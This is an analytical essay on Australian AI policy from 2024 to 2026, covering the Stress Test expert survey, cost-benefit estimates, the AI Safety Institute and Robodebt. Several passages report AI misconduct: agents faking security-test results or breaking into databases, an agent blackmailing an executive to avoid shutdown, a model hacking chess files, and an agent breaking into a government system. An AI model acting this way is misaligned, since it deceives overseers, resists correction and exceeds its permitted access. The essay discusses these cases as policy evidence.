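In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors proposed an AI Act with three main parts. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and a "model scorecard" on each model's dangerous capabilities, including its ability to attack computer systems. A regulator or minister could require developers and deployers to follow recognised international standards as these emerged, so Parliament would not have to write technical rules that soon went out of date. Open-weight models would need stronger safeguards than models on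 a company's own servers. Elsewhere in the submission, the charity asks for mandatory safety tests during development as well as before release. It does not propose a licence for every new model.

Good Ancestors also based its case on timing, citing forecasts that AI with human-like cognitive abilities would arrive within the parliamentary term that began in 2025. It said that the cyber risks would grow even if those forecasts proved optimistic. Events since then are better evidence that legislation is slow than that any particular forecast was right. The government proposed its guardrails in September 2024, and a different scheme may reach Parliament in 2027. A country that starts legislating only after a disaster could spend two or three years without a law while developers release several more generations of models.

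### The AI Legislation Stress Test

The campaigners' main Australian evidence is the AI Legislation Stress Test, which Good Ancestors published on 19 August 2025 with Sadler as lead author and Luke Freeman as co-author. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had just recommended pausing the guardrails until officials worked out which risks existing regulators already covered. Sadler and Freeman presented the Stress Test as an answer to that question.

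They asked 64 experts about five threats:

- an AI agent does its job badly and hides it, for example by inventing the results of a security test;
- an agent does something its user never authorised, such as breaking into a database to finish a piece of market research;
- someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and misuses it;
- a model gives people dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make a biological weapon;
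- an AI laboratory loses control of a model, which might copy itself or improve itself without supervision.

The method came from Britain's National Risk Assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). For each threat, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be.

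| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least moderate harm likely within five years | At least significant harm if it happened | Catastrophic harm if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
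| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

"Likely" meant a chance of 55% or more. Moderate harm started at 9 deaths or A$20 million, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and catastrophic harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

The experts were most confident of harm from unreliable agents, though fewer than half expected it to be very serious. They were least confident of a loss of control, which most thought would be catastrophic. They gave the highest priority to dangerous capabilities, which fell between the two in likelihood and severity. As a group, they put the chance of at least moderate harm from dangerous capabilities at 40–50% over five years and rated the severity at 201 to 1,000 deaths, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion. Multiplying those figures would be a mistake because the probability covers every event that kills nine people or more, while the severity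 rating may describe the much worse event the experts had in mind. The key in *Horizon 2* also gives no period for the deaths and costs, while The Strategist treats them as annual.

The top band has no upper limit, so an accident that killed 1,100 people and one that killed everyone would both count as catastrophic. The Stress Test therefore cannot support or weaken the extinction warning. The missing limit also weakens the claim in The Strategist that loss of control and a pandemic are similar in likelihood and consequence.

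How the authors chose their experts matters a great deal in a survey this small. Australians for AI Safety say that the 64 came from leading universities, law firms and AI laboratories, and Good Ancestors list their fields as AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. Neither document says how the authors found them, how many people declined, or how many already supported an AI Act. The press release quotes, among others, Justin Olive, head of AI safety at the British non-profit Arcadia Impact, and Alexander Saeri, who was a contact for the campaign in 2023 and later led the larger international survey of AI risks. If the authors recruited mainly through their own network, the panel would lean towards people who already thought the risks were serious.

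Suppose that half the panel, 32 people, came from AI safety circles and that all of them called current measures inadequate. The 86% figure for open-weight misuse represents about 55 people, so 23 of the other 32 would still have agreed. For unreliable agents, the threat with the lowest figure, 18 of the other 32 would have agreed. The finding that most of these experts considered the measures inadequate would therefore hold even if the selection was quite biased. The probability estimates depend more on who was selected. Only about a dozen people thought harm from a loss of control likely, so swapping a dozen panel members could double that number or reduce it to almost nothing.

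Experts who answered "inadequate" could also have wanted different remedies, such as more money for existing regulators, a treaty or a licensing scheme. They were judging the measures in place in mid-2025, before Australia had a safety institute or a plan for the six duties. The figures are good evidence that informed people saw a gap at that time, but they don't show how much of it the present proposal would close. One of the scenarios does now look prescient, because ten months later an OpenAI agent in training broke into an outside computer system belonging to the Australian government.

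### Wider support in 2026

Demand for binding rules has since spread well beyond the groups that began it. *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies* (2026), an opinion piece published in the Australian Financial Review on 28 April, argued for regulation without relying on the extinction warnings. Anthropic had limited its powerful Mythos model to selected large American businesses, and OpenAI had similarly restricted a model for cyber defence. The writer suspected that these restrictions were clever marketing, but still objected that Australians depended on decisions made in San Francisco. The piece called for regulation to compel the companies to hand over information.

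Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, went further and called for a licensing regime on behalf of Australia's unions, soon after she became secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions. In October, the joint select committee wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. These experts could see bad results that a company might leave out of a published report, but their value would depend on who paid them and whom they could tell.

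Ministers also changed their language. Charlton told a forum at the University of Sydney in July 2026 that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed the change but asked for more ambition. In November Albanese called the planned safeguards "mandatory", according to *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026). Campaigners who had only asked Husic to recognise the danger in 2023 could, three years later, argue with the government about the details of a law.

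### What Australians tell pollsters

Campaigners often say that the public supports them, and it probably does support regulation in general. They usually cite three surveys.

The first survey is from the University of Queensland. Australians for AI Safety reported in 2024 that 80% of respondents saw AI risk as a global priority. Asked what the Australian government should focus on, respondents most often chose "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". The second is a poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, in which more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The third, by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, appeared in 2025. According to Good Ancestors, it found that half of Australians use AI regularly, 36% are willing to trust it and 78% are concerned about negative outcomes. The campaign's summary in the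 Journal of Cyber Policy adds that half had experienced or seen harm from AI, more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation and fewer than a third thought existing safeguards were adequate.

The campaign documents give no sample sizes and only paraphrase most of the questions, so small differences between these numbers mean little. Kalkine Media's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* reports that 78% want stronger regulation, while *Horizon 2* reports that 78% are concerned. Both may be correct if two questions happened to produce almost the same result, but being concerned about AI is not the same as supporting a law on it.

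None of the poll questions is about compulsory tests for frontier models. Respondents can call AI risk a global priority without giving anything up, and those who want stronger regulation may be thinking of scams, privacy or their jobs. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, nine in ten respondents supported laws against AI-driven misinformation, more than supported stronger regulation in general. Good Ancestors itself says that people's first reaction to AI is often concern about hacks and scams that target older and vulnerable Australians. A politician could use the same polls to justify a law about those harms instead.

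The surveys also weaken the argument that Australians will not adopt AI until they trust it. If half the population uses AI regularly and only 36% are willing to trust it, then at least 14% of Australians use it regularly without trusting it. More trust might still lead to wider use, particularly in hospitals or banks. But the white paper's "2.6x" seems to come from a study by the Tech Council of Australia and Microsoft, in which slow adoption produced 61% less value than fast adoption (1 divided by 0.39 is about 2.6). That study did not show that a safety law would move Australia from slow to fast adoption.

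### Whether a law would be worth its cost

Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, said in the campaign's press release in 2023 that she did not know whether AI was an existential risk, but that surely "common-sense mitigations" were worth having just in case. Cost-benefit analysis can check this intuition by showing how small a risk can be and still justify a law.

To put a dollar value on preventing a death, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay A$55 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay A$5.5 million to prevent one expected death. The Australian government's official value has been between A$5 million and A$6 million in recent years, and this example uses A$5.5 million.

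Suppose that a testing and transparency law costs A$50 million a year, including the regulator's budget and the companies' expenses. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has costed the bill. An AI-assisted attack that killed 1,000 Australians would fall roughly at the start of the Stress Test's catastrophic band. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss is 10 lives a year, or A$55 million. If the chance that everyone in Australia dies, about 28 million people, is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected loss is 2,800 lives a year, or A$15.4 billion. The benefit of the law is the share of these losses it prevents.

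| Share of the risk that the law removes | Yearly benefit, attack that kills 1,000 | Yearly benefit, death of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A$55 million | A$15.4 billion |
| 10% | A$5.5 million | A$1.54 billion |
| 1% | A$550,000 | A$154 million |
| 0.1% | A$55,000 | A$15.4 million |

To cover its cost, the law would have to remove 91% of the attack risk but only about 0.3% of the extinction risk. The first figure would fall to about 4.5% if the attack killed 20,000 people, and further if economic damage were counted. Even so, it matters which argument a campaigner uses. A security threat is easier to believe in than extinction, but a law justified by security has to remove a much larger share of the risk to be worth having.

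The extinction column has its own weakness. The stakes are so large that a law would pass the test if it removed only one three-hundredth of the risk, and nobody could measure an effect that small. By the same arithmetic, a law would fail if it made the risk slightly worse, for example by giving ministers false confidence in a model that had passed a poor test. The value of a statistical life also applies only to small risks. Multiplying it by the whole population gives A$154 trillion, several times what Australians own. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is small enough for the method to make sense, and at that level the method implies that the average person would pay A$550 a year to eliminate the risk.

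The law's side effects on the economy could easily matter more than its direct cost. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) gives A$45 billion a year as the lowest estimate of what AI adoption could add to the Australian economy by 2030. If the law delayed useful products enough to lose 1% of that, its yearly cost would rise from A$50 million to A$500 million, and it would have to remove about 3.2% of the extinction risk to break even. If it increased trust enough to gain 1%, as the campaigners hope, it would pay for itself even if it prevented no deaths.

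So the result depends on how much an Australian law would lower the risk, which no survey has measured. The Stress Test covered experts' views on the adequacy of current measures and the likelihood and severity of harm. The closest evidence comes from the international study led by Saeri, in which the experts expected practical safeguards to lower the chance of catastrophe. But that estimate assumed safeguards well beyond anything one country could require by itself. The benefit of an Australian law would be only the reduction in risk that would not have happened without it, which might be close to zero if overseas developers ignored the law or were already doing what it required.

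## The case for relying on existing law

For well over a year the Australian government accepted much of the campaigners' argument. In January 2024 it concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. That September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) called current regulation "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI and proposed ten mandatory guardrails. In December 2025 the government dropped the guardrails and went back to relying on existing law, as the Productivity Commission and the main business groups had urged. Their case was good against the guardrails, which would have covered a vast range of companies and products, but it is much weaker against a law that covers only a few frontier developers.

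### What the government proposed in 2024

The proposal grew out of a June 2023 discussion paper and an interim response of 17 January 2024, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* (2024). A temporary group of experts led the work. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) lists Kimberlee Weatherall and Bill Simpson-Young among the group's members. Weatherall had signed the pause letter and Simpson-Young had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but the proposals paper is mostly about more familiar harms, such as biased recruitment software, mistaken arrests and deepfake pornography. It covers loss of control in a few sentences and describes the likelihood and severity of that risk as unclear.

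The guardrails would have applied only to "high-risk" AI. A system could qualify in two ways, the first of which was through its use. A company would assess how severe and widespread the system's possible effects were on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, on groups, and on the economy, society, environment and rule of law. Software that judges job applicants from their CVs would count as high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The department asked whether a list of high-risk uses, like those in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill, would be clearer than these principles.

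The government also proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, however customers used them, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with such a model. It defined them as models that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes. Read literally, that includes small models that run on a laptop. The department asked whether to add a compute threshold, and suggested 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded only the lower threshold. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* was among the submissions that asked for a clearer definition.

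Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have had to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates what they see;
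7. let people challenge decisions that affect them;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. assess and certify their own compliance, or have someone else do it.

The fourth guardrail would have required a company to test its model against specific performance targets before putting a system on the market. The developer of a facial recognition system, for instance, would have checked its accuracy for different social groups. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to do adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to draw out dangerous abilities. The duty did not cover internal use of frontier models. It also set no risk threshold, although companies were supposed to reconsider releasing a system if its risks were severe enough. The tenth guardrail did not guarantee independent evaluation, since a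 developer might be allowed to assess itself.

Several guardrails contained transparency duties. Developers would tell deployers about a model's data sources, capabilities, limits and risks, and deployers would report serious failures back to the developer. Authorities could demand test results and other records. The duty most specific to frontier AI, a single sentence under the ninth guardrail, required anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

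The department offered three ways to make all this binding.

| Option | What Parliament would do | Who would enforce it | Main drawback, according to the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector by sector | Amend each relevant law separately | Existing regulators | Slow and inconsistent, and confined to each regulator's current powers |
| Framework law | Define the guardrails once, then amend other laws to refer to them | Existing regulators | Might still not apply to developers |
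| AI Act | Pass one new law with its own duties | A new AI regulator, or an existing one with a larger role | Possible overlap with existing law, and the time and money needed for a regulator |

Only the AI Act would clearly have covered developers. To limit overlap, the department suggested that the Act not apply where an existing law met or exceeded its standards, as the rules for medical devices might.

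### How the guardrails were lost

The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). Some academics agreed that the existing framework was not fit for purpose, including Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. In November the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence backed the third option, a dedicated Act for the whole economy. It wanted the Act to define high-risk AI by principles, supplemented by a list of examples that included general-purpose models such as large language models. The recommendation was nominally about high-risk uses, but it would have bound the developers of frontier models.

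The government had already chosen a different policy by the time it formally answered the committee in 2026. ABC News reported that the government had also abandoned a permanent AI advisory body after spending 15 months and nearly A$200,000 planning it. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW, told the ABC that the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice.

The turning point came in August 2025, when the Productivity Commission, in an interim report on data and digital technology, asked the government to pause all work on the guardrails and to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), is dated 10 December. It came out on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing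 Data and Digital Technologies*. By then ministers had adopted its main recommendation on AI, and the commissioners welcomed the change.

The Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia, Amazon and National Australia Bank were among those who told the Commission that mandatory rules should wait until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. Unions, child safety groups and Good Ancestors disagreed. The Law Council of Australia supported looking for gaps but had reservations about pausing legislation in the meantime.

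### The laws that already apply

Existing laws already apply to AI companies and their customers. A business that sells an unsafe product is subject to consumer law even if the product contains AI, and a hospital that feeds patients' records into a chatbot is still subject to privacy law. Treasury found that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for other goods, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although some definitions, such as "manufacturer", might need changes.

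The Productivity Commission added that few of the risks are wholly new. AI usually makes an old harm easier to cause or more common, and Parliament can deal with the harm without regulating the technology. Its best example is deepfake pornography. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. Police do not have to prove that anyone used AI, so the offence will still apply when people make such images with other tools.

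The main reply is that these laws usually bind the people who use AI and seldom the overseas company that trained the model. The deepfake offence applies to the person who shares the image and does not require the developer to check, before release, whether its model will make such images on request.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had said much the same in 2024. It found that many existing laws put obligations on deployers rather than developers, and that Australia had few rules for the development of AI, unlike gene technology or nuclear technology. One exception is an online safety standard registered in June 2024, under which platforms that distribute open-source models have duties to limit terrorist and child abuse material, as do the riskiest consumer AI services. The standard shows that Australia can adapt an existing law to cover companies further up the supply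 chain. But a similar standard for weapons or loss of control would need new testing and disclosure duties, which would in effect make it a frontier AI law.

ADM+S made a different argument in its submission to the Commission, which was that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply. Someone who suspects that a program wrongly refused them a loan may have a good legal case but no way to prove it. A duty to keep and share records would then make the existing law more effective. The commissioners accepted that this was true of some laws but not all. That is a reasonable objection to imposing the same ten duties everywhere, but it also amounts to conceding that existing law is sometimes not enough.

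### Finding the gaps before filling them

The Commission wanted every relevant agency to carry out a "gap analysis" before the government considered any general AI law. Each agency would ask how people use AI in its field, how much risk this adds, and who can reduce that risk. If existing rules did not cover the added risk, the agency would first try better guidance or enforcement, then amendments, then a new technology-neutral law, and finally a law specific to AI.

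This order of work prevents duplication. Makers of medical devices already have to manage risks and test their products, so a second set of similar duties would cost them money without making patients safer. As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute suggested that officials do a quick, high-level gap analysis while they continued to work on the guardrails. The commissioners rejected this because the government had designed the guardrails without knowing where the gaps were, so it could not say how the guardrails would fit with other laws.

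The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025), published a week or so after the interim report, warned that delaying safeguards could expose people and institutions to significant harm. A more basic problem for frontier models is that the method begins with the uses of AI and assigns each one to the agency that knows that field. A model that escapes from its developer's servers during training has no use yet, and no agency has expertise in such escapes. The medical, consumer and privacy regulators could each correctly report that their own laws were in good order without anyone having examined this danger. Good Ancestors had designed its Stress Test partly to address that gap.

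The Commission also gave an example that supports the case for a new law. A vehicle model has to meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it, because governments judged that technology-neutral rules, such as laws against dangerous driving, would not be enough to prevent harm from defects. Frontier models are similar in that they mostly come from overseas, local users cannot correct a design fault, and one fault affects every copy. The comparison is imperfect because officials know how to test brakes and can stop a car at the port. Still, it shows that a law for frontier developers could pass the Commission's own test for a last resort. The Commission directed its criticism at economy-wide laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and the guardrails.

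### What new duties might cost

The Productivity Commission expects AI to raise Australia's multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over the next decade, and labour productivity by about 4.3%, though it says the uncertainty is considerable. Multifactor productivity is output from a given quantity of labour and capital together, while labour productivity is output per hour of work. Labour productivity rises further because better technology makes it worthwhile for companies to buy more equipment, which makes their workers more productive. In a standard model of economic growth, the increase in labour productivity equals the increase in multifactor productivity divided by workers' share of national income. The Commission's two figures fit that model if the share is about 53%.

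*AI Could Boost the Economy by Billions If Not Hindered by Laws* gives the interim estimate as more than A$116 billion over the decade. Australia's GDP is roughly A$2.7 trillion, and 4.3% of that is A$116 billion, so the figure is probably the extra output in a single year once the full gain has arrived. If the gain built up evenly over ten years, it would grow by A$11.6 billion each year, and a law that delayed all of it by one month would cost nearly A$1 billion a year. The strongest form of the economic argument is that even a short delay to such a useful technology could cost far more than a regulator's budget.

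But the estimate is for AI as a whole and does not measure how much of the gain a particular law would prevent. A narrow law might prevent very little of it. A law that applied to a handful of developers would create no new paperwork for most Australian businesses. They would lose out only if a developer released its models late in Australia, withheld them or raised its prices.

The Commission cites studies of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as evidence that regulation can have a large effect. In these studies, European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to American ones, investment in technology start-ups fell by 24%, and the number of new apps halved. The Commission acknowledges that most of this evidence covers the short term, and that firms may since have adapted. The studies are a fair warning about the guardrails, which would also have applied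 to companies throughout the economy. They are weaker evidence about a testing law, because the European regulation affects almost any business that holds personal data.

Companies also told the Commission that uncertainty about future rules was already discouraging investment, which the Australian Information Industry Association described as a "wait-and-see" effect. Some of these companies cared more about clarity than about avoiding a law. The accounting software company MYOB asked for timelines, definitions and an explanation of who would be liable, and Montu, a health company, said that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". A government can end uncertainty by passing a law as well as by ruling one out. The Australian government instead proposed one scheme, dropped it after 15 months and announced another within a year.

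It is also unclear whether regulation has much to do with some companies' slow adoption of AI. In early 2025, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted it, compared with 33% of firms with fewer than five. Australian businesses as a whole seemed to be behind those in similar countries, even though Australia had no AI Act. The Commission itself says the link with policy is uncertain, and suggests that Australia's generally low business investment may explain part of the gap.

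### Whether a statute would soon be out of date

A law that names a technology can become obsolete when the technology changes, and companies can exploit gaps between its definitions and what they do. The Productivity Commission therefore prefers laws that specify an outcome, such as a ban on discrimination, and leave companies to decide how to achieve it. It criticised the guardrails for regulating processes like testing and record-keeping, which do not directly prevent harm, since a company could complete all the paperwork and still release a dangerous product.

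This preference is sound for most products, because a court can order compensation after something goes wrong and other companies learn from the case. It works badly for a harm so large that no company could pay for it, or one that leaves nobody to sue. In 2024 the department favoured preventive duties for AI partly because of the potential for catastrophic harm. Legislators can also leave the technical standards to a regulator, as Good Ancestors proposed.

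Relying on existing law may not be faster, either. Of the three options the Department of Industry, Science and Resources compared, it thought amending laws one sector at a time might be the slowest way to cover the economy. Each agency would have to find the gaps in its own laws and compete for Parliament's time, and some regulators might have other priorities or lack technical staff.

The Commission's last argument for waiting was that the rest of the world had not agreed on an approach. Australia imports most of its AI, so it has good reason to follow overseas rules. The commissioners reviewed the 38 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Countries and American states with 49% of the OECD's GDP had passed no AI-specific law, those with 35% had passed a broad one, and those with 16% a narrow one. The last group includes California, whose Transparency in Frontier Artificial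 Intelligence Act is on the Commission's list. For frontier models, a law in the state where several of the main developers are based matters more than the average across the OECD. Australia could copy California's duties without being the first to act, though doing so might add little protection.

### The National AI Plan

The National AI Plan of December 2025 made this position government policy. Each agency and regulator kept responsibility for AI harms in its own field, and companies would get voluntary guidance. The government also listed narrower reforms, including possible further restrictions on apps that create fake nude images, small clarifications to consumer law and an updated Privacy Act. Officials would handle a major AI incident under the government's ordinary crisis management framework. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised that if more regulation was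 needed, "the government will not hesitate to intervene".

The department divided the problem into upstream risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how its developer built it, and downstream harms, which people experience when someone uses the model. Regulators would deal with downstream harms under their existing powers. The new AI Safety Institute would study upstream risks, share what it learned and give advice. Under this arrangement, no Australian body could order a frontier developer to address an upstream risk. The department had described the same gap in 2024.

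Ministers had announced the institute a few days before the plan. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, said that Australia "already has strong, adaptive laws" on consumer rights, online safety and competition. Fourteen months earlier, the same government had called the regulatory system unfit for the risks of AI. The two statements can be reconciled because the reviews completed in between covered products and the people who use them, where Australian law is fairly strong. The reviews did not cover how developers train and test general-purpose models, so they gave the government no reason to withdraw its earlier finding on that subject.

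### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The institute opened on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. Paul Salmon, who leads its research on safety science, was due to start in July. Some of its staff have worked at Britain's AI Security Institute or Google DeepMind. The ministers have not said how many people it employs.

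The commentary site hey.paris gives the institute's budget as A$29.9 million, while Weatherall gives A$29.4 million over four years. Either figure comes to about A$7.4 million a year. Weatherall reports that Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its institute and Canada about A$10 million, and that Britain set aside around A$460 million for its own in the 2025 spending review, roughly 16 times the Australian total. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) suggests that the government spend A$100 million a year, about 0.014% of the federal budget.

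With so little money, the institute depends heavily on its partners. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks. The institute's *About us* page also lists as partners the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Through an international network of similar institutes, Australians have taken part in joint exercises on how to test models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether AI agents leak data or can assist in fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises improve testing methods, but developers do not have to pass one before releasing a model.

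The institute also wants to test frontier models itself. A document that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law set a target of 30 April 2026 for starting in-house tests. In July, Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech to the Sydney conference of that name, that the institute was already testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month. He also described two research projects. One, with the Gradient Institute, is about the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, just as drivers can cause congestion even when they all obey the road rules. The other, led by CSIRO, is about how people can check that capable AI systems are doing what they should.

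The institute has no power to compel developers. It cannot demand a model before release, require a developer to hand over its own test results, or delay the release of a model that does badly in testing. It can advise a regulator, but that regulator can act only if the problem falls under the laws it enforces. The government did not propose a separate enforcement body until November 2026, as iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported.

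Charlton's speech is the fullest defence of this system by a minister. He argued that regulators for consumer products, medicines, workplaces and online safety could act sooner than a new authority because they already had laws and understood their sectors. He said this would mean faster rules, not fewer. The claim is plausible for what he called the first horizon of AI safety, which includes unsafe chatbots for children and unfair automated decisions. But his own examples weaken it for the second horizon, frontier risk. In one experiment, an AI agent learned that an executive of a fictional company planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and in 96% of trials it resorted to blackmail. In another, a model that was losing at chess hacked the files that recorded the position of the pieces. No consumer or medical regulator is responsible for finding such behaviour before a model is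 released.

Charlton also said that governments have to respond to frontier risks before they can fully prove them, because it may be too late once the evidence is undeniable. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of legislating only as a last step, after finding the gaps. Like the campaigners, he compared AI with aviation, but an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, and the institute he was praising had no such power over a model. The same week, the prime minister announced mandatory national standards for AI.

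## The case for aiming the law at present harms

Many of the Australians who objected to relying on existing law, including legal scholars, unions and consumer groups, want binding rules mainly for the harm AI already does to people, rather than for frontier models. Some doubt the extinction warnings, but their position does not depend on that doubt. Kimberlee Weatherall signed the pause letter, but her July 2026 assessment of the government's plans began with scams, cloned voices, chatbots that had isolated teenagers, and "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

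The main attraction of starting with present harms is that a government can measure whether a rule works, for example by counting complaints about fake nudes before and after it passes one. No such count is possible for a law meant to prevent extinction. There is also usually someone to hold responsible for a present harm, such as the employer who bought the rostering software or the agency that sent the letter. A law that binds only a handful of developers would not cover most of these organisations.

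The workplace is a good example. The Victorian Trades Hall Council (2024) told the state's parliament that the uses of management software include setting schedules, informing decisions about hiring and dismissal, and analysing workers' emotional state. None of this requires a frontier model. A Lowy Institute commentary predicts that workplace AI will be among the first uses whose effects citizens notice.

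However, the opacity that ADM+S described to the Productivity Commission can make harms hard to trace. Courts have also done little to settle who is liable. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026), legal scholars José-Miguel Bello y Villarino of the University of Sydney and Henry Fraser of the Queensland University of Technology point out that there have been almost no test cases in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. The case for a law on uses therefore rests partly on making harms traceable, through duties to explain decisions and keep records.

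### What the unions want

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) has made specific demands based on this argument. In *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024), it supported a Senate committee's proposals to require employers to identify and reduce the risks of AI, and to give workers rights to consultation. It has since asked for compulsory consultation before an employer introduces AI, and for enforceable agreements on job security, retraining and data collection. According to iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*, the ACTU wants a new regulator and a national AI Act to back these agreements.

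*For All of Us* (2026), a John Curtin Research Centre report with similar aims, warned of surveillance, unsafe workloads and insecure jobs. It called on the government to set up a task force on AI and re-examine the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment law, ABC News reported. The SDA, the union for retail and fast-food workers, supported the report, so it is better evidence of what unions want than of how common the harms are.

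Unions support a frontier law. When the government announced its six duties for frontier companies in November 2026, the ACTU responded with *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* and said such protections should be a precondition for training frontier models in Australia. It also wanted protection from companies that use AI to cut jobs or intensify work, and pointed to 850 job cuts that Qantas had announced the same day. Qantas was outsourcing work as well as using more AI, so the figure is not a count of people replaced by AI. Safety testing cannot meet all of the unions' concerns, because testers look for systems that malfunction or do something dangerous, while an employer may cut jobs because a system works well.

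### Robodebt

The best-known Australian case of harm from an automated system is Robodebt, a federal scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Cabinet approved it in 2015, and its online system began in September 2016. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with tax office records. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year, so the scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then lost her job and received benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those 13. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each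 dollar she earned above A$150 (a simplified version of the real rules), the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight and a total debt of A$5,525, even though she owed nothing.

In its response to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, the Australian Government cited figures that add up to about 1.15 million reviews, not all of which produced a debt. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and in July 2023 the royal commission called it a "costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms", as LSJ reported.

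The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The table compares those recommendations, applied as if they had been law in 2015, with the closest duties in a law on frontier models.

| Stage of Robodebt | Duty under a law on automated decisions | Nearest duty under a frontier-model law |
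|---|---|---|
| Ministers approve the scheme | None; checking that a policy is lawful is a job for government lawyers | None |
| The agency builds the program | Make the business rules and algorithm available to independent experts | Risk assessment and outside evaluation, but only of frontier models |
| Letters go out | Disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works | A published safety framework, but only from a frontier developer |
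| Someone disputes a debt | Provide a clear path to review | None |
| The same error recurs in thousands of cases | Let an audit body examine the program's accuracy and fairness | Incident reports, but only from frontier developers |

The frontier law would have made no difference at any stage, because Robodebt used no AI model and involved no frontier developer. Making the rules available would probably have mattered more than any other duty in the middle column. A welfare lawyer who saw that the program averaged annual income could have worked out the example above in a few minutes.

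Even a law on high-risk uses of AI might have missed Robodebt, since many definitions of AI exclude a fixed formula. The privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026 avoids this problem by referring to "a computer program". Under official guidance, according to Neely, an agency cannot escape the rule by having a person review the output. But the rule only requires a statement in a privacy policy. Few welfare recipients would read that statement, and it would not have stopped any of the debts.

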